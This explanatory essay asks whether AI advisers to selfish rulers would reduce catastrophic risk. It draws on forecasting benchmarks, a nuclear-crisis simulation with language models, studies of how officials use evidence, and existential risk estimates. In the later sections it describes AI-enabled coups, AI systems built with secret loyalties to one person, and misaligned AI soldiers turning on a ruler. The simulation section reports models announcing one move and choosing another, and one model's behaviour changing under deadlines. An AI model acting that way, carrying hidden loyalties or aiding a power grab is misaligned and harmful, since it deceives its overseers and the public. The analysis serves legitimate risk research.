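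Leaders might use AI to reinforce their own beliefs as well as their subjects'. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken users' faith while others strengthen it. They choose the second kind for everyone, including themselves, and then compete to show the greatest devotion. He hopes that explaining this danger in advance would help some authoritarian leaders avoid getting "high on their own supply", since they might not want the delusions either. He would also deny powerful models to regimes that want them for propaganda, although freely downloadable models make this harder. The warning has to come early, because leaders who already believe their own propaganda will probably dismiss it as the enemy's.

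### How accurate is AI advice?

An honest adviser can still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, in which AI models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. They are scored by their average squared error, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, which was better than the general public but worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who scored 0.081. The Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, so the gap may already have closed.

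Even so, such a test is a poor measure of how well an adviser judges rare disasters. Suppose the ruler from the earlier examples, who will accept a risk of up to 2%, faces a true risk of 3%, and the adviser estimates it at 1%. The ruler will wrongly accept the risk, yet under this scoring rule the error adds on average only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to the adviser's score. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in 2025 was fifty times as large. An adviser could therefore rank first and still make the mistakes about small probabilities that matter most here.

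A good forecaster may also answer the wrong question. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice one author hoped to see in imagined, important future situations where people might consult AI. The models often went straight into detailed analysis, even when it should have been clear that they lacked the background to make it useful. The author wanted them to point out how much was at stake and ask whether the person should consult others, gather more information or consider other options. The models also mentioned overlooked ethical considerations less often than the author would have liked.

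This was one person's judgment, without scores, but the first fault matters even to a selfish ruler. The president who ordered reassuring speeches about the pneumonia outbreak needed an adviser that would first check whether silence would help him win. The missing ethical considerations matter less here because the argument is about selfish rulers, who would ignore them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

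*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) is the most widely reported test of AI judgment under pressure. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

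On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The choices ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened an all-out strike in 76%. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The table shows how each model behaved. The win rates exclude games a model played against itself.

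| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |

The most important result for anyone choosing an adviser is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When the game had a fixed last turn and defeat was close, it escalated sharply and usually won. A government that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

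The models' forecasts also failed when they mattered most. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, but it chose a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes. The American analysts of 1984 had similarly dismissed signs of Soviet fear as propaganda.

Headlines about bloodthirsty AI went further than the evidence. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the game's random accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and none of the 46 accidents could make an action milder. The models' moves led to three all-out nuclear attacks. Two happened when accidents escalated less severe actions chosen by GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

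Sources also differ on what the 95% figure measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports nuclear threats in 95% of simulations, while Payne's paper gives the same percentage both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side used nuclear weapons.

A more basic problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and the game counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes L small compared with G, because a player who loses a nuclear war ends up little worse off than one who loses any other way. A model that escalated may therefore have understood the game correctly. A real ruler who would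 die in the war should want different advice, and we can't tell from the study whether the models would have given it.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave but very little about how people would. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and says much less about how to end a war or live with defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials are more doubtful in private, but those conversations rarely reach the training data.

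If Panda and Reddie are right, the same bias could affect advice to a real leader. Payne cites an earlier experiment with a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts. He acknowledges that his own sample was small and that newer models may behave differently. But a model that forecasts well may still give a ruler bad advice about when to back down.

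### Do officials act on what they learn?

AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would follow an AI's advice on nuclear war against their own judgment. Political leaders are usually self-confident, and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share important decisions. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so openly relying on it would hurt an elected leader politically.

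That is a good argument against expecting rulers to obey an AI, but its advice can matter even if they don't. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that language models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". An adviser that raises a ruler's estimate of a risk from 1% to 3% may change the decision, even though the ruler remains fully in charge.

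The best experiments on whether officials respond to evidence concern much smaller matters than catastrophes. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to see the results of policy studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs in response to the results. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

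So evidence alone can change what governments do, though most of the mayors' decisions stayed the same. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) found that American cities often ignored their own results. Thirty cities had run 73 trials of ways to improve their communications with residents, and they adopted the tested changes only 27% of the time. The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether they did. Cities were much more likely to change a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

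*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers, development workers and researchers changed their beliefs more when a programme worked better than they had expected than when it worked worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

Both habits would be dangerous in a ruler. Suppose a ruler refuses any plan whose risk seems higher than 2%. The ruler believes a plan's risk is 0.5%, and a reliable adviser puts it at 5%. If the ruler moves halfway towards the adviser's figure, the new estimate is 2.75% and the ruler refuses. If the ruler moves only a quarter of the way because the figure is bad news, the estimate is about 1.6%, and the ruler goes ahead just as they would have without the adviser, despite partly believing accurate advice.

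It is unclear how far these findings apply to rulers facing catastrophe. A president who might die has more reason to heed advice than a mayor who might collect more tax. But reminder letters are cheap, offend hardly anyone and are supported by controlled trials. Ways of preventing nuclear war can't be tested in such trials, and they may require a ruler to give up a weapon or a prize that he has promised to supporters. Al-Hamdani's warning was accurate and urgent, and Saddam's survival depended on it, but to act on it Saddam would have had to admit that his whole plan was wrong.

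A ruler could prepare by first using an AI adviser on smaller questions, such as harvests, budgets and local elections, and recording who was right. Reading about other people's errors made the officials Friedman studied less overconfident, and a record of the ruler's own errors might do more. After a few hundred forecasts on these smaller questions, the ruler would know whether to trust the adviser more than his generals on everyday matters. He would still have little direct evidence on whether to trust its estimate that the chance of disaster is 3% and not 1%.

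## How much of the total risk would harm rulers too, and how much could better judgment remove?

A ruler who follows a sound adviser makes the world safer overall only if shared-interest catastrophes make up enough of the total risk and the same advice doesn't add too much to the risk of conflicting-interest ones. Nobody has measured either quantity, but several people have published estimates of the separate risks, and we can sort these by whether the ruler responsible would be harmed too.

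### Sorting Ord's estimates

The fullest set of estimates is in *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord estimated the chance that each of about a dozen dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that never ends. Most of his estimates also appear in a database that the researcher Michael Aird compiled the same year. Ord did not calculate the shares in the table below or consider which rulers would lose.

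| Cause | Ord's estimate | Share of the sum | Would the ruler responsible lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 53% | Yes, if nobody controls the AI |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 18% | Almost certainly, but a group that wants everyone dead may be responsible |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | 18% | Unknown |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and permanent tyranny | 2% | 11% | Sometimes, but a tyrant gains |
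| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | 0.2% | 1% | Probably not within the ruler's lifetime |
| Natural dangers | 0.02% | 0.1% | No ruler is responsible |

The estimates add up to 19%. Ord's own total is a little lower, about one in six, partly because adding the estimates counts some futures twice.

Nuclear war is the clearest example of a catastrophe that would harm rulers too, but it makes up only half a percent of the sum of Ord's risk estimates. More than half of the sum comes from AI, so the answer depends mostly on which outcomes Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes.

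Ord explained the 10% figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put the chance at about 50% that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and at 20% that they would then lose control of their future. That describes a takeover by misaligned AI, which would ruin the ruler who built it. But his book also mentions developers who want AI to win wars or maximise profits, and people who deliberately misuse it. It is unclear whether the 10% includes these cases, which matters because a ruler who used obedient AI to hold power forever would lose nothing.

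A survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett gives some idea of how specialists would divide the risk from AI. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they contacted replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In three of the scenarios, people lose control to AI: one hostile system quickly takes over the world, many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence turn out to be uncontrollable, or AI gradually steers the world towards goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The median respondent gave these three scenarios a combined 50%. The remainder covered wars that AI had made worse, intentional misuse, and scenarios not described in the survey.

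The respondents disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one gave a figure of 70% or more, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Also, not every loss of control would hurt the ruler responsible. If AI took decades to steer the world off course, the ruler who deployed it might die, still rich and powerful, before anyone noticed.

But some deliberate uses of AI would hurt the ruler. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates "misuse" risks, which come from human decisions, from "accident" risks such as takeover by misaligned AI. Its examples of misuse include a war of extinction fought with aligned AI. Such a war would presumably kill the ruler who started it.

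The next table shows what share of Ord's sum would harm the ruler under different assumptions. It always counts nuclear war. It leaves out the unforeseen and "other" dangers, because we can't tell who would lose from most of them.

| How much of Ord's 10% for AI would harm the ruler | If engineered pandemics count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 71% | 53% |
| Half of it | 44% | 27% |
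| None of it | 18% | 0.5% |

An engineered pandemic bad enough to end civilisation would hurt any ruler, which is a reason to count it. The reason against counting it is that a death cult could release the disease without any ruler having made a mistake. Ord's explanation of his AI figure supports the top row, but the survey makes the middle row hard to dismiss.

Other estimates of the overall danger are very different. James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020) argues that Ord greatly overstates the dangers from AI and pandemics. Aird's database lists Fodor's own figures as 0.05% for unaligned AI, 200 times lower than Ord's, and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics, more than 16,000 times lower. Fodor warned readers not to take these numbers very seriously, and he considered only one route to an AI catastrophe. Even so, AI makes up an even larger share of his total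 than of Ord's. People who disagree enormously about how dangerous the century is can therefore still agree that most of the danger comes from AI.

Surveys of AI researchers, such as the one by AI Impacts, don't settle this question either, because a single figure for extinction risk combines the danger from mistakes with the danger from people who know what they are doing.

### Counting deaths instead of permanent losses

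Nuclear war matters far more if we count deaths. Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019), combined historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1.1%, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. If those rates lasted a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 67%, and the chance of an American-Russian one about 32%.

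Ord's 0.1% estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is hundreds of times smaller than the estimates for nuclear war itself. Someone who accepts both must believe that nearly all nuclear wars would leave enough survivors to rebuild civilisation. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people and destroy the government that started it.

Rodriguez also reports the views of experts at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Their answers imply about a 30% chance that nuclear wars will kill at least a million people by 2100, a 10% chance that they will kill a billion, and a 1% chance that they will kill everyone.

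*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about five times the 0.074% they gave nuclear war. But they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 4% compared with about 2%. The experts gave higher estimates throughout and ranked AI first on both questions, although its lead was much smaller for mass deaths.

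Counting deaths helps the case for advisers in two ways. It gives more weight to nuclear war, which has at least some history to learn from. It also removes most seizures of power from the total, since a dictator could rule forever without killing a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction will reasonably object to leaving out those seizures of power, since they are the danger the sceptic is worried about.

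### How much of the danger comes from mistakes?

A catastrophe that would ruin a ruler can happen without any mistake by the ruler. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) identifies fourteen ways a nuclear war could begin. In some, a state deliberately strikes first after a conventional war or another crisis escalates. In others, a state retaliates because it wrongly believes another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. A technical fault or a military exercise may have misled it, or it may have mistaken a terrorist's bomb or an accidental explosion for such an attack.

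Retaliating against an attack that never happened is always a mistake, and a deliberate first strike may involve mistakes too. Estimating the share of the risk that comes from error requires a probability for each route to war. Baum and colleagues collected sixty historical incidents as a first step, but declined to give probabilities because they would have had to guess too much.

Dividing one published estimate by another to get the share tells us almost nothing about how often leaders would start a war by mistake, because the estimates differ by as much as a factor of ninety. The median estimate for *inadvertent* war between the United States and Russia in the fault-tree model of Barrett and colleagues was 0.9% a year, more than twice the 0.38% that Rodriguez gives for *every* kind of war between them. Her figure matches the plain average of that 0.9%, the 0.24% implied by a survey of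 security experts, and the 0.01% implied by a set of superforecasts.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of his 3.3% estimate for pandemics comes from laboratory escapes. He said that scientists who alter a virus to study it may make it somewhat worse, but not thousands of times worse, so an escape would be very unlikely to kill everyone. He worries more about military programmes, which try to make diseases much deadlier, and about groups that want to kill all of humanity, though such groups have fewer resources. Experts at the 2008 conference also rated weapons as a greater risk than accidents in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. According to Aird, they gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the worst nanotechnology accident a 0.5% chance.

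Estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, also in Aird's database, leave the question open. They put the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019%, and from a global pandemic at between 0.0000016% and 0.008%. Aird thinks the pandemic range refers to natural pandemics but may include accidental releases. The risk from such pandemics could therefore be anything from less than a hundredth of the risk from deliberate attacks to about forty times that risk.

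If Ord is right, accurate advice about laboratory safety would remove only a little of the pandemic risk. Advice to governments that wrongly expect a biological weapon to spare their own people might remove more.

### From the share to the reduction

To estimate how much risk advisers could remove, we can multiply four numbers:

reduction = S × E × C × F

S is the share of total risk that would harm the ruler. E is the part of that share that comes from rulers' mistakes. C is the part of *that* which a ruler could prevent after learning the truth, and F is the chance that the ruler follows the advice. With figures chosen only for illustration,

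0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06,

so advisers would remove 6% of the total risk.

The 0.8 is slightly above the highest figure in the earlier table. The 0.5 for mistakes is a guess. Lacey reports in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* that Ord told a seminar "no one can imagine such a world-changing event happening on their watch". If he is right, many leaders neglect these dangers because they misjudge them. But rulers also take risks knowingly, to win a prize or because they fear a rival. The 0.5 for control allows for dangers that a ruler understands but that another country or a terrorist group is creating. The 0.3 is close to the rate at which American cities adopted changes they had tested, although rewriting a letter to residents is very different from giving up a weapon.

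Small changes to these guesses change the result a lot. If the numbers were 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, advisers would remove less than half a percent of the risk. If they were 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, advisers would remove about 26%. Finnveden thinks well-calibrated beliefs about AI would cut his probability of a takeover by more than half, which implies that E × C is above 0.5 for AI, compared with 0.25 in the illustration. If his figure held for all shared-interest risk, the reduction would be at least 12%.

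Averages can also mislead, because the rulers who make the worst mistakes may be the ones who listen least. Suppose half of all rulers follow good advice 50% of the time and the other half follow it 10% of the time. The average is 30%, as in the example. But if the poor listeners cause 80% of the avoidable risk, the figure that matters is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%,

and the reduction falls from 6% to 3.6%.

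Removing even 6% of the total risk would be valuable. If the total risk is one in six, that would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, which is ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Few policies could plausibly achieve as much. But the same advisers might add as much risk somewhere else, cancelling the gain.

### What the same advice does for a ruler who wants permanent power

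Finnveden also co-wrote the most detailed study of that danger, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country.

Today, anyone plotting a coup needs other people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. A small part of an army can therefore win by convincing the rest that everyone else has already accepted the new government, which is why plotters capture radio stations. Civilians must cooperate as well. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society opposed it.

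If AI could replace soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer have to persuade them. Forethought describes three ways in which this could lead to a coup. A president could insist that military robots obey him alone. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into each new generation, until secretly loyal AI controlled the army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outwit everyone else.

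The danger of exclusive access applies directly to AI advisers. A president could ask one how to get loyal systems into the army despite public opposition, or how to find weaknesses in the constitution. In one imagined scenario, the head of a government AI project fears that military officials will misuse his technology. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. He later orders combat robots to surround the White House, and so becomes a dictator by following good advice on how to prevent harm.

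Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, though he called the number "very made up". He considered it likely that a few companies would control very powerful AI and that their leaders would use it to gain influence. He was less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as inserting secret loyalties, or that it would work. He suggested giving two such steps a 40% chance each, for a combined chance of 16%, but wondered whether his estimate should be higher because presidents and company leaders are separate threats.

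In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson again guessed about 10%, this time for the next thirty years, and perhaps 2% without AI. He thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already have far fewer people to overcome.

Davidson considers AI-enabled coups more important than terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases. One reason is that many people want more power, whereas very few want everyone to die and all powerful people want defences against a plague. This suggests that most of the remaining danger lies in seizures of power.

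Not every coup would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose half of the coups in Davidson's 10% led to a permanent tyranny over most of the world. That would add 5 percentage points to the 19% from Ord's list, or about a fifth of the new total, if we ignore any overlap with the tyrannies Ord already counts.

If conflicting-interest catastrophes make up 20% of the total risk and advisers make them 30% more likely, the increase is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which cancels the 6% gain. If they were 10% of the total and everything else harmed the ruler, advisers could make them about 68% more likely before the gain disappeared. If they were 40% of the total, an increase of about 11% would cancel the gain.

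An increase of 30% is plausible, since an adviser would produce it by raising a coup's chance of success from 30% to 39%. Advice on gaining power also faces fewer obstacles than a warning, because the plotter already wants to act and controls much of the plan. A ruler who refuses to hear that a war would go badly may welcome a plan for staying in office.

However, honest advice would discourage some plotters. Many people who attempt a coup overrate their chances, and an adviser could tell them so. A plotter who relies on AI soldiers also has to trust them, and Davidson points out that secretly misaligned soldiers may carry out the coup and then replace the new dictator. An adviser who explained this would give even a power-hungry president a reason to wait, but only until researchers know how to make AI reliably obedient.

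### Advisers that refuse to help with a coup

An adviser could warn about false alarms, epidemics and untested AI but refuse to help anyone seize power. Forethought recommends rules of this kind, under which AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help people evade security or insert secret loyalties into AI. It also wants several independent groups to test whether the systems follow these rules.

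Such a restriction would still allow much useful advice. An adviser could tell a president that a missile warning is probably false without explaining how to arrest the opposition. An adviser could have told Saddam Hussein that the Americans would march on Baghdad without helping him find his domestic enemies.

Other questions serve both purposes, so the adviser can't tell from the question alone which purpose the asker has. A careful ruler should ask whether an AI system will reliably follow orders before he gives it weapons, because the answer might prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. A plotter would ask the same question to find out whether the system would support a coup, which is one of Forethought's own examples. A president who fears a military coup needs to know which generals are loyal, and so does a president who plans to replace the generals with his friends.

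A plotter could also divide the work into innocent-looking pieces. Davidson told AXRP that building a surveillance state involves many narrow tasks, which makes it hard to block. The law will not always help the adviser decide, because authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and Forethought expects that leaders could use AI to write careful justifications for their orders. A rule strict enough to stop every plot would also stop a lot of legitimate government.

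But the separation doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In the example where gains and losses cancel, suppose refusals cut the increase in conflicting-interest risk from 30% to 10%, but excessive caution removes a quarter of the useful advice. The gain falls from 6% to 4.5% of total risk and the harm falls from 6% to 2%, so total risk drops by 2.5%. If the refusals also annoyed rulers into following warnings only 10% of the time instead of 30%, the gain would shrink to 1.5%, less than the remaining 2% harm.

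A bigger problem is that the people most able to stage a coup may also be the most able to remove the restriction. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already use versions with few safeguards, and that a chief executive or head of state could demand one, citing productivity or national security. Refusals are therefore most useful when someone else can enforce them, for example through contract terms that the developer builds into the system, in which case the ruler no longer has a fully obedient AI.

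Rulers might accept this if it applied to their rivals too. A president has reason to fear a coup by the head of an AI company, who has reason to fear the president. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders should support strong protections while they don't know who would win. A coup is a conflicting-interest catastrophe for whoever carries it out, but every other ruler in the country would lose, and a selfish ruler's adviser could point this out.

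### Giving everyone an adviser

Another approach is wide access to AI, which helps the plotter but also helps the people who might resist. Forethought wants developers to share powerful AI with several independent institutions, and it wants governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he would watch whether companies share their best strategic tools with political parties and different parts of government.

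Singh's account of coups suggests one way better judgment could prevent them. A minority of an army can win if those in the majority each wrongly believe they are alone in opposing the coup. If trustworthy advisers told each commander what the other units were really doing, the bluff might fail. Such advice would help much less against a robot army. Davidson imagines one in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Everyone might know exactly what was happening and still be unable to stop it.

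Wide access would also help prevent shared-interest catastrophes that any one of several rulers could cause. It would raise C in the earlier formula, because fewer of the remaining dangers would come from uninformed rulers abroad.

Some kinds of help, however, become more dangerous as more people receive them. If wide access doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 3.3%, total risk would rise by almost 18%, three times the gain in the example. It is safe to give everyone forecasts of an epidemic, but not instructions for starting one. It would make sense to share forecasting, fact-checking and legal analysis with the public, while courts, legislatures and independent inspectors monitor the few people who use AI to design weapons.

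That would still leave an imbalance. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought warns that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI begins to speed up its own development. An opposition party might then be no match for a president who has a newer model.

Both remedies are weakest in autocracies, where a ruler may control the courts, the army and the companies that supply the AI. Davidson told AXRP that preventing such rulers from cementing their power sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". American companies could refuse to sell them advanced AI, or sell only versions with safeguards. He expects this only to delay the problem, because China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies.

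Some of these rulers command nuclear weapons, and their subordinates are often afraid to bring them bad news. Refusing to sell such rulers good advisers may make their rule less secure, but it also makes them more likely to misread a false alarm. Other countries could reduce this risk by giving them the warnings without the adviser, for example by publishing epidemic forecasts, sharing missile launch data and releasing AI safety test results. This information would not help a ruler much in planning a purge, but it would help prevent mistakes only if he trusted information from his rivals.
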